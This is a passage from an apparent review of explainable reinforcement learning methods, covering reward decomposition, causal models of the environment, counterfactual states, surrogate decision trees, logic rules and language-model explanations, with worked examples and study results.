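The method is less useful when rewards are rare. If the next reward is more than $N$ steps away, it is hidden in the last entry. Grouping several steps into each entry extends the range. For off-policy agents, though, groups of five steps mean that each training record contains four further actions that an older policy chose, and the method doesn't correct for them. This may be why the retrained agents' Q-values stayed closest to the original agents' when each entry covered a single step.

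### What retraining did to game scores

Towers and colleagues used published DQN agents as teachers for new networks that produce the longer output. Each new network first learned from a million steps in a teacher's replay buffer and then played for four million steps. An extra term in the loss encouraged it to choose the same actions as the teacher. The table gives the final scores for agents that predicted 25 single steps.

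| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 | +3% |
| Space Invaders | 1324 | 1444 | +9% |
| Ms Pacman | 2433 | 2756 | +13% |

The agents evidently still played well with the new output. Any gains may have come from the retrained agents' extra training rather than from the new output. Retraining agents in the same way without the new output would have separated the two effects. The scores in the table come from a single training run per game, though runs with other settings, repeated three times, also approached the teachers' scores. Training was about 10% slower, partly because the teacher's network had to run alongside the new one.

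*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) suggests using a retrained agent either to replace the original or to explain it. Replacing the original is safer, because the retrained agent's lists of expected rewards determine its own choices. The original agent has only totals, and a retrained agent with the same totals may expect different rewards at different times.

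### Splitting the values of a finished agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) explains a finished policy without retraining the agent. It trains a separate explainer to predict what will happen at each future step, such as whether a taxi will pick up its passenger. The explainer learns the expected discounted total over the first step, the first two steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the next. For the robot going down from B without the key, the totals are −1, −1.9 and 6.2. The last two differ by 8.1, and dividing by the discount factor of 0.81 gives the reward of 10 at the third step.

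The training data can come from a different policy that explores more. This matters because a fully trained policy rarely takes actions with lower estimated value, and a contrastive explanation has to predict their outcomes too. Temporal Reward Decomposition uses its shifted lists to learn the outcome at each step directly from such data. Ruggeri and colleagues say this is impossible, so they learn totals first.

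In their experiment, a taxi had to fetch and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, and each move had a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. They compared two states that differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would probably collect the passenger after four or five steps and finish about five steps later. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. The explanation revealed a threshold the policy had learned, which its Q-values did not show.

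The researchers also calculated the true probabilities and compared them with the explainer's predictions. They found mean squared errors below 0.0006 in every case and concluded that the explanations were reliable. But the largest errors were much bigger. For actions the policy chose, the largest error in an event's probability averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 across ten runs, depending on the event. For actions it did not choose, the range was 0.21 to 0.78. Contrastive explanations are therefore most at risk of a serious mistake.

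The taxi explainer shows that training can produce this kind of explanation for a finished agent, which Yau and colleagues had ruled out. However, the explainer learned from experience of the real taxi world, so it predicts what the policy will bring about there, which can differ from what the agent expects. If the taxi's Q-values had come from a misleading buffer, the explainer would not have shown it.

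### Whether people can use expected rewards

Towers tested Temporal Reward Decomposition on 100 people. He trained four agents to play Ms Pacman, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision and had to identify the agent's goal. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. For Temporal Reward Decomposition, they saw a chart of the expected rewards with a one-sentence summary written by the language model GPT-4o. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

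| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Chart and summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants who saw expected rewards identified the agent's goal more often than the 25% that guessing would give, but mostly because of one goal. They recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, and each of the others about 30% of the time. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the sign alone. Surviving gave a reward at every step, dots every two or three steps, and pills and ghosts every 20 to 30 steps, but most participants could not use these differences. Towers thinks they lacked the technical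 knowledge, and one wrote that they would not feel confident identifying goals "from a graphical analysis".

For each decision, the videos also showed what happened next in a similar situation, which Towers found by searching a store of the agent's past play. People may recognise a goal more easily from events than from a series of expected rewards, although the videos also contained more information than the charts.

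In an earlier survey, Towers asked people only for their opinions. On average, they rated three kinds of video explanation between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 5, and saliency maps 2.5. The Ms Pacman survey suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. Participants rated the expected rewards lowest of the four explanations, yet answered more questions correctly with them than with the saliency maps or the descriptions of the next action. Participants' average confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.16).

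## Explanations from a causal model of the environment

A causal model of the environment represents how actions change the world, so people can use it to explain why an action is worth taking and what another action would have done. A list of expected rewards or future states shows what should follow from an agent's choice, but not how one event leads to another. For example, the robot's expected visits from A include E and later B with the key, but someone who didn't know about the lock could not tell from them why the robot goes to E.

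### A graph of actions and their effects

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model, which adds actions to a structural causal model. Each variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it, instead of the usual one, because the causes of a change depend on what the agent does.

Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds a base and an army and tries to destroy the other's. The agent can build a supply depot, build a barracks, train marines (soldiers) or attack. Its state has nine variables, such as the number of workers. Explaining its actions takes three steps:

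1. Someone who knows the game draws a graph by hand. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and carries the action that makes the link work. For example, arrows run from depots and from barracks to the size of the army, and both carry the action "train marines". The variables at the ends of the chains, destroyed enemy units and destroyed buildings, represent the reward.
2. During training, a regression method fits the equations to records drawn from the agent's stored experience. Each record updates only the equations for the action it contains.
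3. To explain an action, a program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the reward.

Suppose a record shows an agent with 12 workers building a depot and then having two depots. This record updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers when the agent builds a depot.

Old experience does less harm to a causal model of the environment than to explanations of a policy. The rules of the game stay the same throughout training, so a record of what a depot does is equally valid whether an early policy or the final one built the depot. The equations will still be unreliable in situations that appear in few records.

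### Answering "why" and "why not"

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot. In the causal chain, more depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. Madumal and colleagues call the full chain a complete explanation.

Because a long chain could overwhelm people, they also define a minimally complete explanation, which includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the reward, and the reward variables. The StarCraft II chain is so short that this leaves nothing out. But if the robot's key opened a box containing a lever, and the lever opened the door to the exit, the minimally complete explanation would be that the robot fetched the key to get the door open and reach the exit. This omits the box and the lever, so a listener who doesn't know about them may not see how the key helps.

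Now suppose someone asks why the agent didn't build a barracks instead. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and an army of 22. The program finds a second set of values, under which building a barracks would have been the best choice, and compares it with the actual state. Only the number of depots differs, with 1 in the actual state and 3 in the second set. The program therefore answers that building a depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The answer leaves out everything that is the same in both sets, such as the size of the army.

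Madumal and colleagues describe 3 depots as the best value at that moment, but it is unclear how the program arrives at that number. Their formal definition uses the equations to simulate only the variables that building a barracks would affect. In their example these are the barracks, the army and the destroyed enemies, so the number of depots would stay at 1.

### From good actions to the agent's choices

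Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. They used the equations to estimate the new value of a variable after each possible action, then predicted that the agent would choose the action with the largest change. They assumed that the agent acts where it can make the most difference. The method worked well in StarCraft II but poorly in several other tasks.

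Better equations alone would not solve this problem. Suppose we know exactly how each move changes the robot's score. In E, going up changes it by −1 and going right, into the pit, changes it by −10. The program ignores the sign of the change, so it would predict that the robot steps into the pit.

The same team addressed the problem in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They point out that the equations describe the environment and not the policy, so the equations explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. They added a small decision tree as a surrogate. The table shows how often each method predicted the next action correctly, with the equations fitted by the best of three regression methods.

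| Task | Equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Walking on two legs | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree did better in every task, though only slightly in LunarLander. This was expected, since it learned to predict actions directly. But it learned from state-action pairs drawn evenly from all of training, so it partly imitates earlier versions of the agent. Training it only on the final policy's choices might have made it more accurate.

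The new explanations combine the tree with the causal graph. In one example, the tree selects building a depot after testing the size of the army (4) and the number of barracks (1). The method keeps only the tests on variables that lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. The army is on the chain from depots to destroyed enemies, but barracks are not, so the explanation includes only the army. However, the agent's choice may well depend on the number of barracks, since the tree that imitates the agent tests that number.

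The team also wanted explanations to cover later actions. When they asked 30 people to explain what StarCraft II agents did, many of the 240 answers mentioned a future action, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, where one event enables a second, which causes a third. Similarly, picking up the key brings the robot no reward but enables it to go right from B. The team trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict the later action that the current one enables, which they call the distal action. The explanation for training marines might then be that the agent's army is still too small and that more marines will enable an attack.

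The original model had helped people predict an agent's actions in a study with 120 participants. In a new study, 90 people each worked through three scenarios: one without explanations, one with the original kind and one with distal explanations. In a cooperative building task, participants chose the right action 81% of the time with distal explanations, 50% with the original ones and 46% with none. Knowing what the agent would do later was especially useful in this task because participants had to choose their own next action to help it. In the other two scenarios, participants did better with distal explanations than with none, but the smaller lead over the original kind could have been due to chance.

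### Counterfactual states

Another way to explain a choice is to give a counterfactual state, a state in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the robot in B with the key would have gone down if it had not had the key.

*Distal Explanations* finds such states by moving a value just past a threshold in the decision tree. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot because the tree chooses a depot whenever there are more than two barracks. The method lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, and the tree then chooses to build another barracks. A game can't contain 1.99 barracks, so a usable answer would be that the agent would have built another barracks if it had had two.

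Rounding is enough in this case, but other impossible states are harder to notice. If marines come only from barracks, no game could reach an army of 22 without ever having had a barracks, even though all the values are whole numbers. Changing one variable at a time easily produces such combinations. The robot in E without the key is another example. The network's output for that state is a guess, so any claim about what the robot would have done there is also a guess, and nobody could check it in ordinary play.

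A counterfactual state therefore has to be reachable, but where it must be reachable from depends on what the explanation is for. The robot passes through B without the key at the start of some episodes, so a statement about that state describes behaviour it has learned. But the robot can't drop the key, so it can't reach that state from B with the key. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to understand the policy, but someone who wants to change what the robot does next needs a state that is reachable from the present one.

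A simple way to find reachable states is to search the replay buffer for states in which the current policy chooses a different action, since some earlier policy must have reached each of them. The current policy may no longer visit some of these states, so a stricter search would use only that policy's recent episodes. The search should also measure distance by the number of moves between two states rather than the number of features that differ. B with the key and B without it differ in only one feature, but getting from the first to the second takes a new episode.

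### Discovering the graph from data

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) replaced the hand-drawn graph with one that a program finds in the agent's stored experience. The program draws an arrow from one variable to the next value of another only if the two are still statistically related once we know all the other variables and the action. For example, the number of depots tends to rise as a StarCraft II game goes on, but the program draws no arrow from time to depots. Once we know how many depots there are and whether the agent is building one, knowing the time doesn't help predict how many there will be next.

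Neural networks then learn the equations, including how strongly each variable matters under each action. To explain an action, the program simulates the agent's next few steps and traces every path from the action to the reward. In a task where the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible, the paths showed that building a depot helps by allowing the agent to build barracks and by raising the limit on marines.

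Yu and colleagues tested the method in a small environment they had filled with misleading correlations. The method classified 99.3% of the possible dependencies correctly. Accuracy was 97.0% when they searched for a separate graph for each action, and 90.0% when they skipped the search and relied on the networks' weights. Without the search, the StarCraft II explanations included the false claim that depots increase with time.

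The method requires a short list of meaningful variables. The game's interface provides hundreds, which Yu and colleagues reduced to six by hand. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) also rely on experts to choose the variables, but they change how the program finds the arrows. They argue that tying arrows to actions produces trivial explanations in games with many units. For instance, an arrow from attacking units to damage on the enemy's base shows only what people could already see by watching.

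CausalXRL instead estimates how a change in one variable affects the next change in another while the rest stay fixed. It draws an arrow if the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero. It fits one statistical model for each ordered pair of variables, so 12 variables require 132 models. By comparison, the tests Yu and colleagues used can become far slower as the graph grows.

These estimates are correct only if the list includes every variable that affects both the cause and the effect. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, the experts' list included the number of units of each type but not their positions. Suppose enemies near the base kill some of the agent's workers and also lead it to build more soldiers. If the list leaves out where the enemies are, soldiers may appear to reduce the number of workers.

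Zhang and colleagues report that CausalXRL predicted agents' behaviour accurately in four standard tasks. In a small exploratory study, experts found CausalXRL useful for inspecting high-level strategies in MicroRTS. Their opinions are encouraging, but they don't show whether the causal links in the model were correct.

### Why an agent succeeds or fails

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain why whole episodes go well or badly. They run a trained policy and add a small random amount to each action before it takes effect. Because these changes are random interventions, the experimenters can measure their causal effect on the total reward, not just a correlation.

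An episode contains too many states and actions for people to take in, so the method reduces them to a single number $Z$, from which it predicts the total reward $Y$:

$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}$$

$Z$ is a sum of learned scores for the value of each variable at each moment. A heat map of the scores shows which values contribute to success and when. A second learned function converts the nudges into a change in $Z$. Training adjusts both functions until the reduced model responds to nudges as the real system does. For example, if pushing slightly harder near the end of an episode raises the average total reward by 3, the reduced model should predict a rise of about 3.

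One test used two policies that swing a pendulum upright. The heat map for the first policy showed that it did better when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise than when it started on the left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random, so the bias came from the policy. Average rewards from the two sides confirmed the bias. The second policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the reduced model correctly indicated that more force in the opposite direction would help.

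Kekić and colleagues also explained a policy for a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. Swinging forward too early led to low rewards, and the arm had more trouble with balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls fit the pattern for difficult balls.

Two different reductions could fit the same data and give conflicting explanations. Kekić and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of causal models, a perfectly fitting reduction is unique apart from its scale and starting point. In practice the fit is only approximate, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the pendulum and table tennis explanations are the only possible ones. The method suits tasks with continuous actions and a modest number of variables. For policies that act on images, the images would first have to be turned into variables.

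These explanations describe the agent's results, not the reasons for its actions. For example, the first pendulum policy is better at swinging clockwise, but that doesn't mean it aims to swing that way.

### The causes of a planner's choice

Some agents compute their policy from a Markov decision process, an explicit model of the environment that lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state and the rewards. Because this model is part of the computation, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, build a causal model of the computation itself. They can then ask whether an action depends on the current state, a reward, a transition probability or the value of a future state.

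By their definition, a variable is a cause of an action if changing its value would change the action. It still counts as a cause if other variables have to change first, as long as changing those alone would leave the action the same. If $k$ others have to change, the variable's responsibility is $1/(1+k)$. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, averages this over many combinations of values, so a variable also scores higher if more of its possible values would change the action.

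In one example, a robot at a junction can go left or right but can't be sure which of four goals it will reach. It goes left. The table gives each goal's reward, the chance of reaching it, and the reward's responsibility for the robot's choice.

| Goal | Reward | Chance if it goes left | Chance if it goes right | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −50 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
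| 3 | −40 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

A rough calculation that ignores the cost of moves shows where these scores come from. Going left is worth 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 2, and going right is worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 40 = −38.6. Going right would become better if goal 3's reward rose above about 1 or goal 1's fell below about −21. Lowering goal 2's reward to the minimum of −100 would reduce the value of going left to −28, which is still better than going right. Goal 4's reward is already at the maximum of 100, and lowering it would make going right worse.

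In this scenario, the robot lost 1 point for each repair. When Nashed and colleagues gave it 2 points per repair instead, goal 1 stopped being a cause. The explanation exposed a badly designed reward, which led the robot to go left to a service point and repair itself over and over, never visiting goal 1.

Checking every combination is too slow for large problems, so MeanRESP can also use a random sample. The sampled version never identifies a variable as a cause when it isn't, but it can miss a real cause. If a variable has a responsibility of 0.3, the chance of missing it in ten samples is at most 2.8% (0.7 to the tenth power).

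In one study, about 200 people ranked explanations of a simulated car's lane changes and preferred the causal explanations to those from earlier methods that used the same kind of information. For a move to the right, one earlier method's explanation was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. Participants may have preferred the causal explanations only for their extra detail, and the study did not test whether they understood the car better.

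### Whether the agent uses the graph

Nashed and colleagues analyse the calculation that produces the planner's actions. A network trained by trial and reward has no list of rewards and probabilities that an analyst can edit. MeanRESP can still test which inputs affect the network's choice, but that gives a how-explanation. A why-explanation requires a separate model of the environment, and that model can describe the environment correctly even if the agent bases its choices on something else.

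Only an intervention revealed that Agent A, which Déletang and colleagues trained in the T-shaped maze, was following the floor. A correct graph of the maze would still support the explanation that the agent went left to get the pill, because the graph has an arrow from reaching the pill to the reward. Accurate predictions of ordinary play, such as the 94.7% in StarCraft II, are therefore weak evidence that an agent uses the links in a graph.

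A stronger test would be to create the counterfactual state and watch the agent. In the "why not" example, experimenters could give the StarCraft II agent two extra depots, change nothing else and see whether it builds a barracks. If it builds another depot anyway, the explanation describes good play but not how this agent chooses. If it builds a barracks, the number of depots affects its choice, though perhaps not because depots allow a larger army.

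To test that reason, the experimenters would have to change the rules so that armies could grow without depots. An agent already trained under the old rules would probably keep building depots, but one trained from scratch under the new rules should learn not to. If so, the link between depots and armies explains why the first agent learned to build depots, even if nothing in its network represents that link.

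An incorrect graph can sometimes reveal more about an agent than a correct one. In the marine-building task, Yu and colleagues' program found a graph with no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the minerals that pay for everything. They concluded that the agent had not built enough workers to reveal the connection. They had also trained the agent on experience simulated with the same causal model. If the arrow was missing throughout training, the agent could not have learned that workers bring in money, so a correct graph would have suggested a reason for building workers that the agent could not have had.

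This reasoning does not apply to a model fitted after training. Yu and colleagues fitted one to a trained LunarLander agent and found no causes for whether the craft came to rest. They concluded that coming to rest was not important in the agent's policy. But the agent had learned without this model, so the result shows only that they could not identify what brings the craft to rest from the data collected afterwards.

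## Keeping explanations simple

A causal chain, a list of expected rewards or a set of rules can be correct and still be too long to use. Researchers shorten explanations by limiting the number of reasons given, the information an explanation can use, or the size of the model used to approximate the policy. Giving fewer reasons leaves out some of what the agent's Q-values include. Limiting the information can change what the agent learns if it also has to learn from the reduced information. A smaller model will choose a different action from the agent in some states.

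### The fewest reasons that justify a choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten explanations based on reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value by type of reward. Their "minimal sufficient explanation" includes only the advantages needed to outweigh an action's disadvantages, and only the disadvantages needed to show why those advantages are necessary.

Suppose a LunarLander agent prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing. The table gives the Q-value for firing minus the Q-value for doing nothing, split by type of reward.

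| Type of reward | Difference |
|---|---|
| Crashing | +8 |
| Speed | +5 |
| Angle | +2 |
| Distance from the pad | −4 |
| Fuel | −6 |

The disadvantages of firing add up to 10, so the explanation needs the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than 10. The 8 is not enough alone, and 8 + 2 only equals 10. The answer is {8, 5}, which adds up to 13. In general, if $\Delta_c$ is the difference for reward type $c$, the total disadvantage is

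$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

and the positive side of the explanation, $\text{MSX}^+$, is the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than $d$. A program can find it by adding advantages from the largest down until the sum exceeds $d$.

The negative side shows why fewer advantages would not do. It starts from what remains of the positive side without its smallest member:

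$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

Here $v$ is 13 − 5 = 8. The negative side is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than $v$. Fuel alone, at 6, is too small, so the set is {−6, −4}. These two disadvantages total 10, which outweighs either the 8 or the 5 alone, so both advantages are necessary.

The full explanation therefore keeps four of the five reasons, so it is only slightly shorter. If the disadvantages had been −9 and −1, the −9 alone would have been enough, and the explanation would have kept three reasons.

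A short explanation of this kind can also mislead. When the robot in E goes up instead of right, the differences are 9 for the exit, 10 for the pit and −1 for moves. Either advantage alone outweighs the −1, so the method picks the larger one. The explanation is that the robot goes up to avoid the pit, despite the −1 for moves. This is enough to justify going up over going right, but it leaves out the exit, which is the reason the robot fetched the key. If the pit's penalty were 8 instead of 10, the explanation would include the exit and leave out the pit.

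Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a stricter definition in 2009. They assumed that every unlisted reason has its worst possible value, so the listed reasons must justify the action whatever values the others have. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that this makes explanations longer. Their version uses the values the agent predicts, since those determine its preference.

### Limiting what an explanation can draw on

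Reward decomposition shows which types of reward favour an action, but not which parts of the state those values depend on. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, address this by giving each type of reward its own reduced view of the state. One network turns the state $s$ into features $\psi(s)$. For each reward type $i$, another network produces a mask $m_i(s)$, a set of numbers that multiply the features and so keep or suppress them. The masked state is

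$$z_i = m_i(s)\,\psi(s)$$

Training adjusts these networks to meet four aims:

1. Sufficiency: each masked state should contain enough to predict its part of the reward. A reward network $R$ makes the predictions, and training minimizes the gap between their sum and the actual reward, $\lVert \sum_i R(z_i,a) - r \rVert$.
2. Sparsity: each mask should remove as much as possible. Training maximizes $\sum_i H(s \mid z_i)$, the uncertainty about the full state that remains when only the masked state is known. In practice, this means penalizing large mask values.
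3. Orthogonality: different masked states should have little in common. Training minimizes $\sum_{i \neq j} I(z_i; z_j)$, the information they share.
4. Invariance: the features should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Training maximizes the similarity between $\psi(s)$ and $\psi(s')$, where $s'$ is an altered copy of the state.

For Atari games, Lu and colleagues treat the displayed score as irrelevant. They make the altered copy by splitting the screen into amplitude and phase with a Fourier transform, then blending the amplitude with that of a screen without the score. They leave the phase, which carries most of the information about shapes, unchanged.

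The aims have to balance one another, because a mask that keeps everything is sufficient and one that keeps nothing is perfectly sparse, but neither explains anything. In a small 4-by-4 test grid, an agent gains 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. The state consists of the coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. The ideal treasure mask removes only the monster's coordinates, and the ideal monster mask removes only the treasure's. Both keep the agent's position, so even ideal masks overlap.

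### Learning from masked states

Lu and colleagues compared two ways of using the masks. In Q-Mask, the agent knows the separate rewards and learns each part of its Q-value with Juozapaitis and colleagues' update, but from the masked state $z_i$ instead of the full state. Q-Mask replaces the first of the four aims with the requirement that the masks support accurate Q-values. In R-Mask, the agent knows only the total reward. It predicts the parts of that reward from the masked states and learns its Q-values from the full state. Both versions train on batches from a replay buffer.

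This difference affects what a mask can explain. In Q-Mask, whatever the mask removes cannot influence the agent's choice. In R-Mask, the mask shows what predicts the reward, but the agent's Q-values may depend on something else. When Lu and colleagues replaced the full states with masked ones, R-Mask agents chose the same action in 84.6% of cases in Gopher, where a farmer defends carrots from a gopher, but in only 65.8% in MsPacman.

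The table gives game scores after 10 million steps.

| Method | Q-values learned from | Gopher | MsPacman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Full state | 7,881 | 5,810 |
| Q-Mask | Masked states | 8,079 | 5,818 |
| R-Mask | Full state | 8,671 | 6,962 |

Reward decomposition and Q-Mask agents both have access to the separate rewards, so they make the fairest comparison. Their scores were nearly equal, which suggests that learning from masked states reduced performance only slightly. R-Mask did best in both games. Lu and colleagues call the comparison rough and don't report how much these scores varied.

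A second set of results, measured in the rewards used for training, shows a larger drop in score in MsPacman, where Q-Mask reached 19.75 and R-Mask 27.86. A version of Q-Mask without the sparsity and orthogonality losses also learned from masked states, but it reached 29.94. Its masks kept about 83% of the state by Lu and colleagues' measure, while the full Q-Mask's kept about 0.03%. The full Q-Mask therefore probably scored lower because its masks removed too much, not because it learned from masked states. In Gopher, the full Q-Mask kept 78% of the state and scored slightly more than the version without the two losses (13.56 against 12.17), but the difference is well within the spread of the results.

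In the treasure world, Q-Mask's masks were much closer to the ideal ones than R-Mask's, but its average return was slightly lower, at 1.97 against 2. Lu and colleagues suggest that early in training, before the agent has learned the task, a mask can filter out something the agent needs.

Lu and colleagues judged R-Mask's masks clearer in the Atari games. In one Gopher state, the agent preferred moving left to moving left while striking. Moving left had a Q-value 0.396 higher for the gopher reward and 0.047 lower for the hole-filling reward. The mask for the gopher reward highlighted the farmer and the gopher, which shows where the larger difference came from. In MsPacman, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, because Pacman can eat a ghost only after eating a pill. The method also needs a task with several types of reward. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the masks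 help other people.

### Small models that stand in for the policy

Researchers build a surrogate tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, by fitting it to the agent's recorded choices. The tree's early mistakes may lead it to states the agent never visits, for which it has no training examples. To address this, an algorithm called DAgger lets the tree act, records what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to the enlarged data.

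Larger decision trees usually match the agent's actions more often, with diminishing returns. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to a network controlling simulated drones that cooperate to capture targets. A tree 10 levels deep chose the same action as the network in 91.2% of states. Agreement rose to 95.4% at 12 levels, 97.9% at 15 and 98.3% at 20. Going from 15 to 20 levels added 0.4 percentage points of agreement but increased the number of tests in the tree from about 1,800 to about 4,200.

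Better inputs improved the tree more than extra levels did. With the drones' raw observations, a 15-level tree reached 78.2%. Farooq and Iqbal raised this to 97.9% by giving the tree features such as the distance to the nearest target, which can replace many tests on coordinates.

Even with 97.9% agreement, the tree chose differently from the networks about four times per drone in a 200-step episode. These disagreements were spread unevenly, with 68% occurring where a drone had at least three others within communication range and 7% close to a collision. The tree was therefore a good guide to collisions (an estimated probability of 0.3%, against 0.2% for the networks) but a poorer guide to whether the drones would capture every target (43.8% against 48.2%).

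A larger surrogate can also be less faithful. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, found that a tree with 100 leaves, or end points, matched a power-grid agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes matched it in 63.3%. They drew three actions per state at random from the agent's probabilities, so the training data contained conflicting actions for the same state. They think the small tree picked out the most common action while the forest blended the conflicting ones.

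Another approach is to grow a large tree and cut it back. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove the branches that the tree uses least, measure the return, and undo any cut that lowers it too far, since some rarely used branches are crucial. In most tasks, the return dropped sharply only once the tree shrank below a certain size. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, they could cut a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss. The maximum of 1,024 leaves was too few for two simulated walking and running tasks. The HalfCheetah tree's return was 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its agent, and the Walker2d tree's was 1,815, compared with 3,917.

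Performance can change unevenly as a tree shrinks. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the return fell from 236.5 at 1,024 leaves to 137.9 at 116, then rose to 206.4 at 32. Returns varied so much between episodes that some of this may be chance.

If the aim is only to have a readable policy, a program can search for one that fits in a small decision tree instead of copying an existing agent. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) does this for tasks with a known model, and one of its trees was 38 times smaller than a tree built to represent a given policy. The search failed on some tasks, including a maze, that needed trees more than eight levels deep. A tree found this way can replace an agent trained on the same task, but it can't be used to explain that agent because the two may behave quite differently.

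Qian and colleagues shortened what people see by printing only the tops of their trees. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) instead restricts the tree itself, which can use only five of 156 inputs at each node. The restricted tree copies the game-playing policy less accurately because it loses many small corrections, but the inputs shown are exactly the ones it uses.

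### Logic rules

Rules can be shorter than a tree because they need not cover every state. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) describe each recorded state with facts chosen by a person, such as "a shelf is one cell to the north". A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the agent's choices. For a DQN agent driving through a road junction, the rules depend mainly on the distance to crossing vehicles, and the agent speeds up only if nothing is in its way. One rule for a warehouse robot is to go forward if it carries nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

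These rules are easy to read but cover little of what the warehouse robots do. Veronese and colleagues found that the rules implied about 8% of the actions the robots chose early in training and almost 30% at the end. The share grew most for loading a shelf, which has one clear purpose, and barely changed for movements, which the robots can combine in many ways. The loading rules also held up best in larger warehouses.

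Even a high share would not prove that the rules predict behaviour. The measure checks only the moments when the robot took the action, so a rule to go forward in every state would score 100% for going forward. Veronese and colleagues' program discourages such rules during learning, but a reader could not tell from the score alone whether it had avoided them.

### Putting a tree's decision into words

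A large tree can still give a short explanation of one decision, because only the tests on the path from its root to a leaf apply. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) turn such a path into ordinary language in three steps:

1. Fit a tree to the agent's recorded choices with DAgger.
2. Follow the tree from the root to the leaf for the current state, and write out the tests it passes.
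3. Give these tests to a language model, with a description of the task and some examples, and ask it to explain the action.

The main task was a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. An engineer who moves east might be exploring or heading for rubble. If the decision path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew which strategy each agent was using. When an exploring agent made an ambiguous move, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of samples if it was given the decision path. It never identified the strategy when given a record of states and actions instead, or when given neither, because it assumed that the agent was there to rescue people.

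The path's brevity was a weakness when an agent was about to complete a goal. At that point, for agents that put rescue first, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40% of samples when given the path and 75% when given the record of states and actions. The path contained the tests behind the current move but little about what would follow it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 university students. Participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with the path-based explanations as with none, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. The odds were 14 times as high as with explanations written from states and actions, and 18 times as high as with the path's tests put into a fixed template. These two weaker kinds of explanation therefore seem to have made predictions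 worse than no explanation did. The template and the path-based explanations came from the same path, so the wording evidently mattered a great deal. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the path-based explanations and ones written by a human expert.

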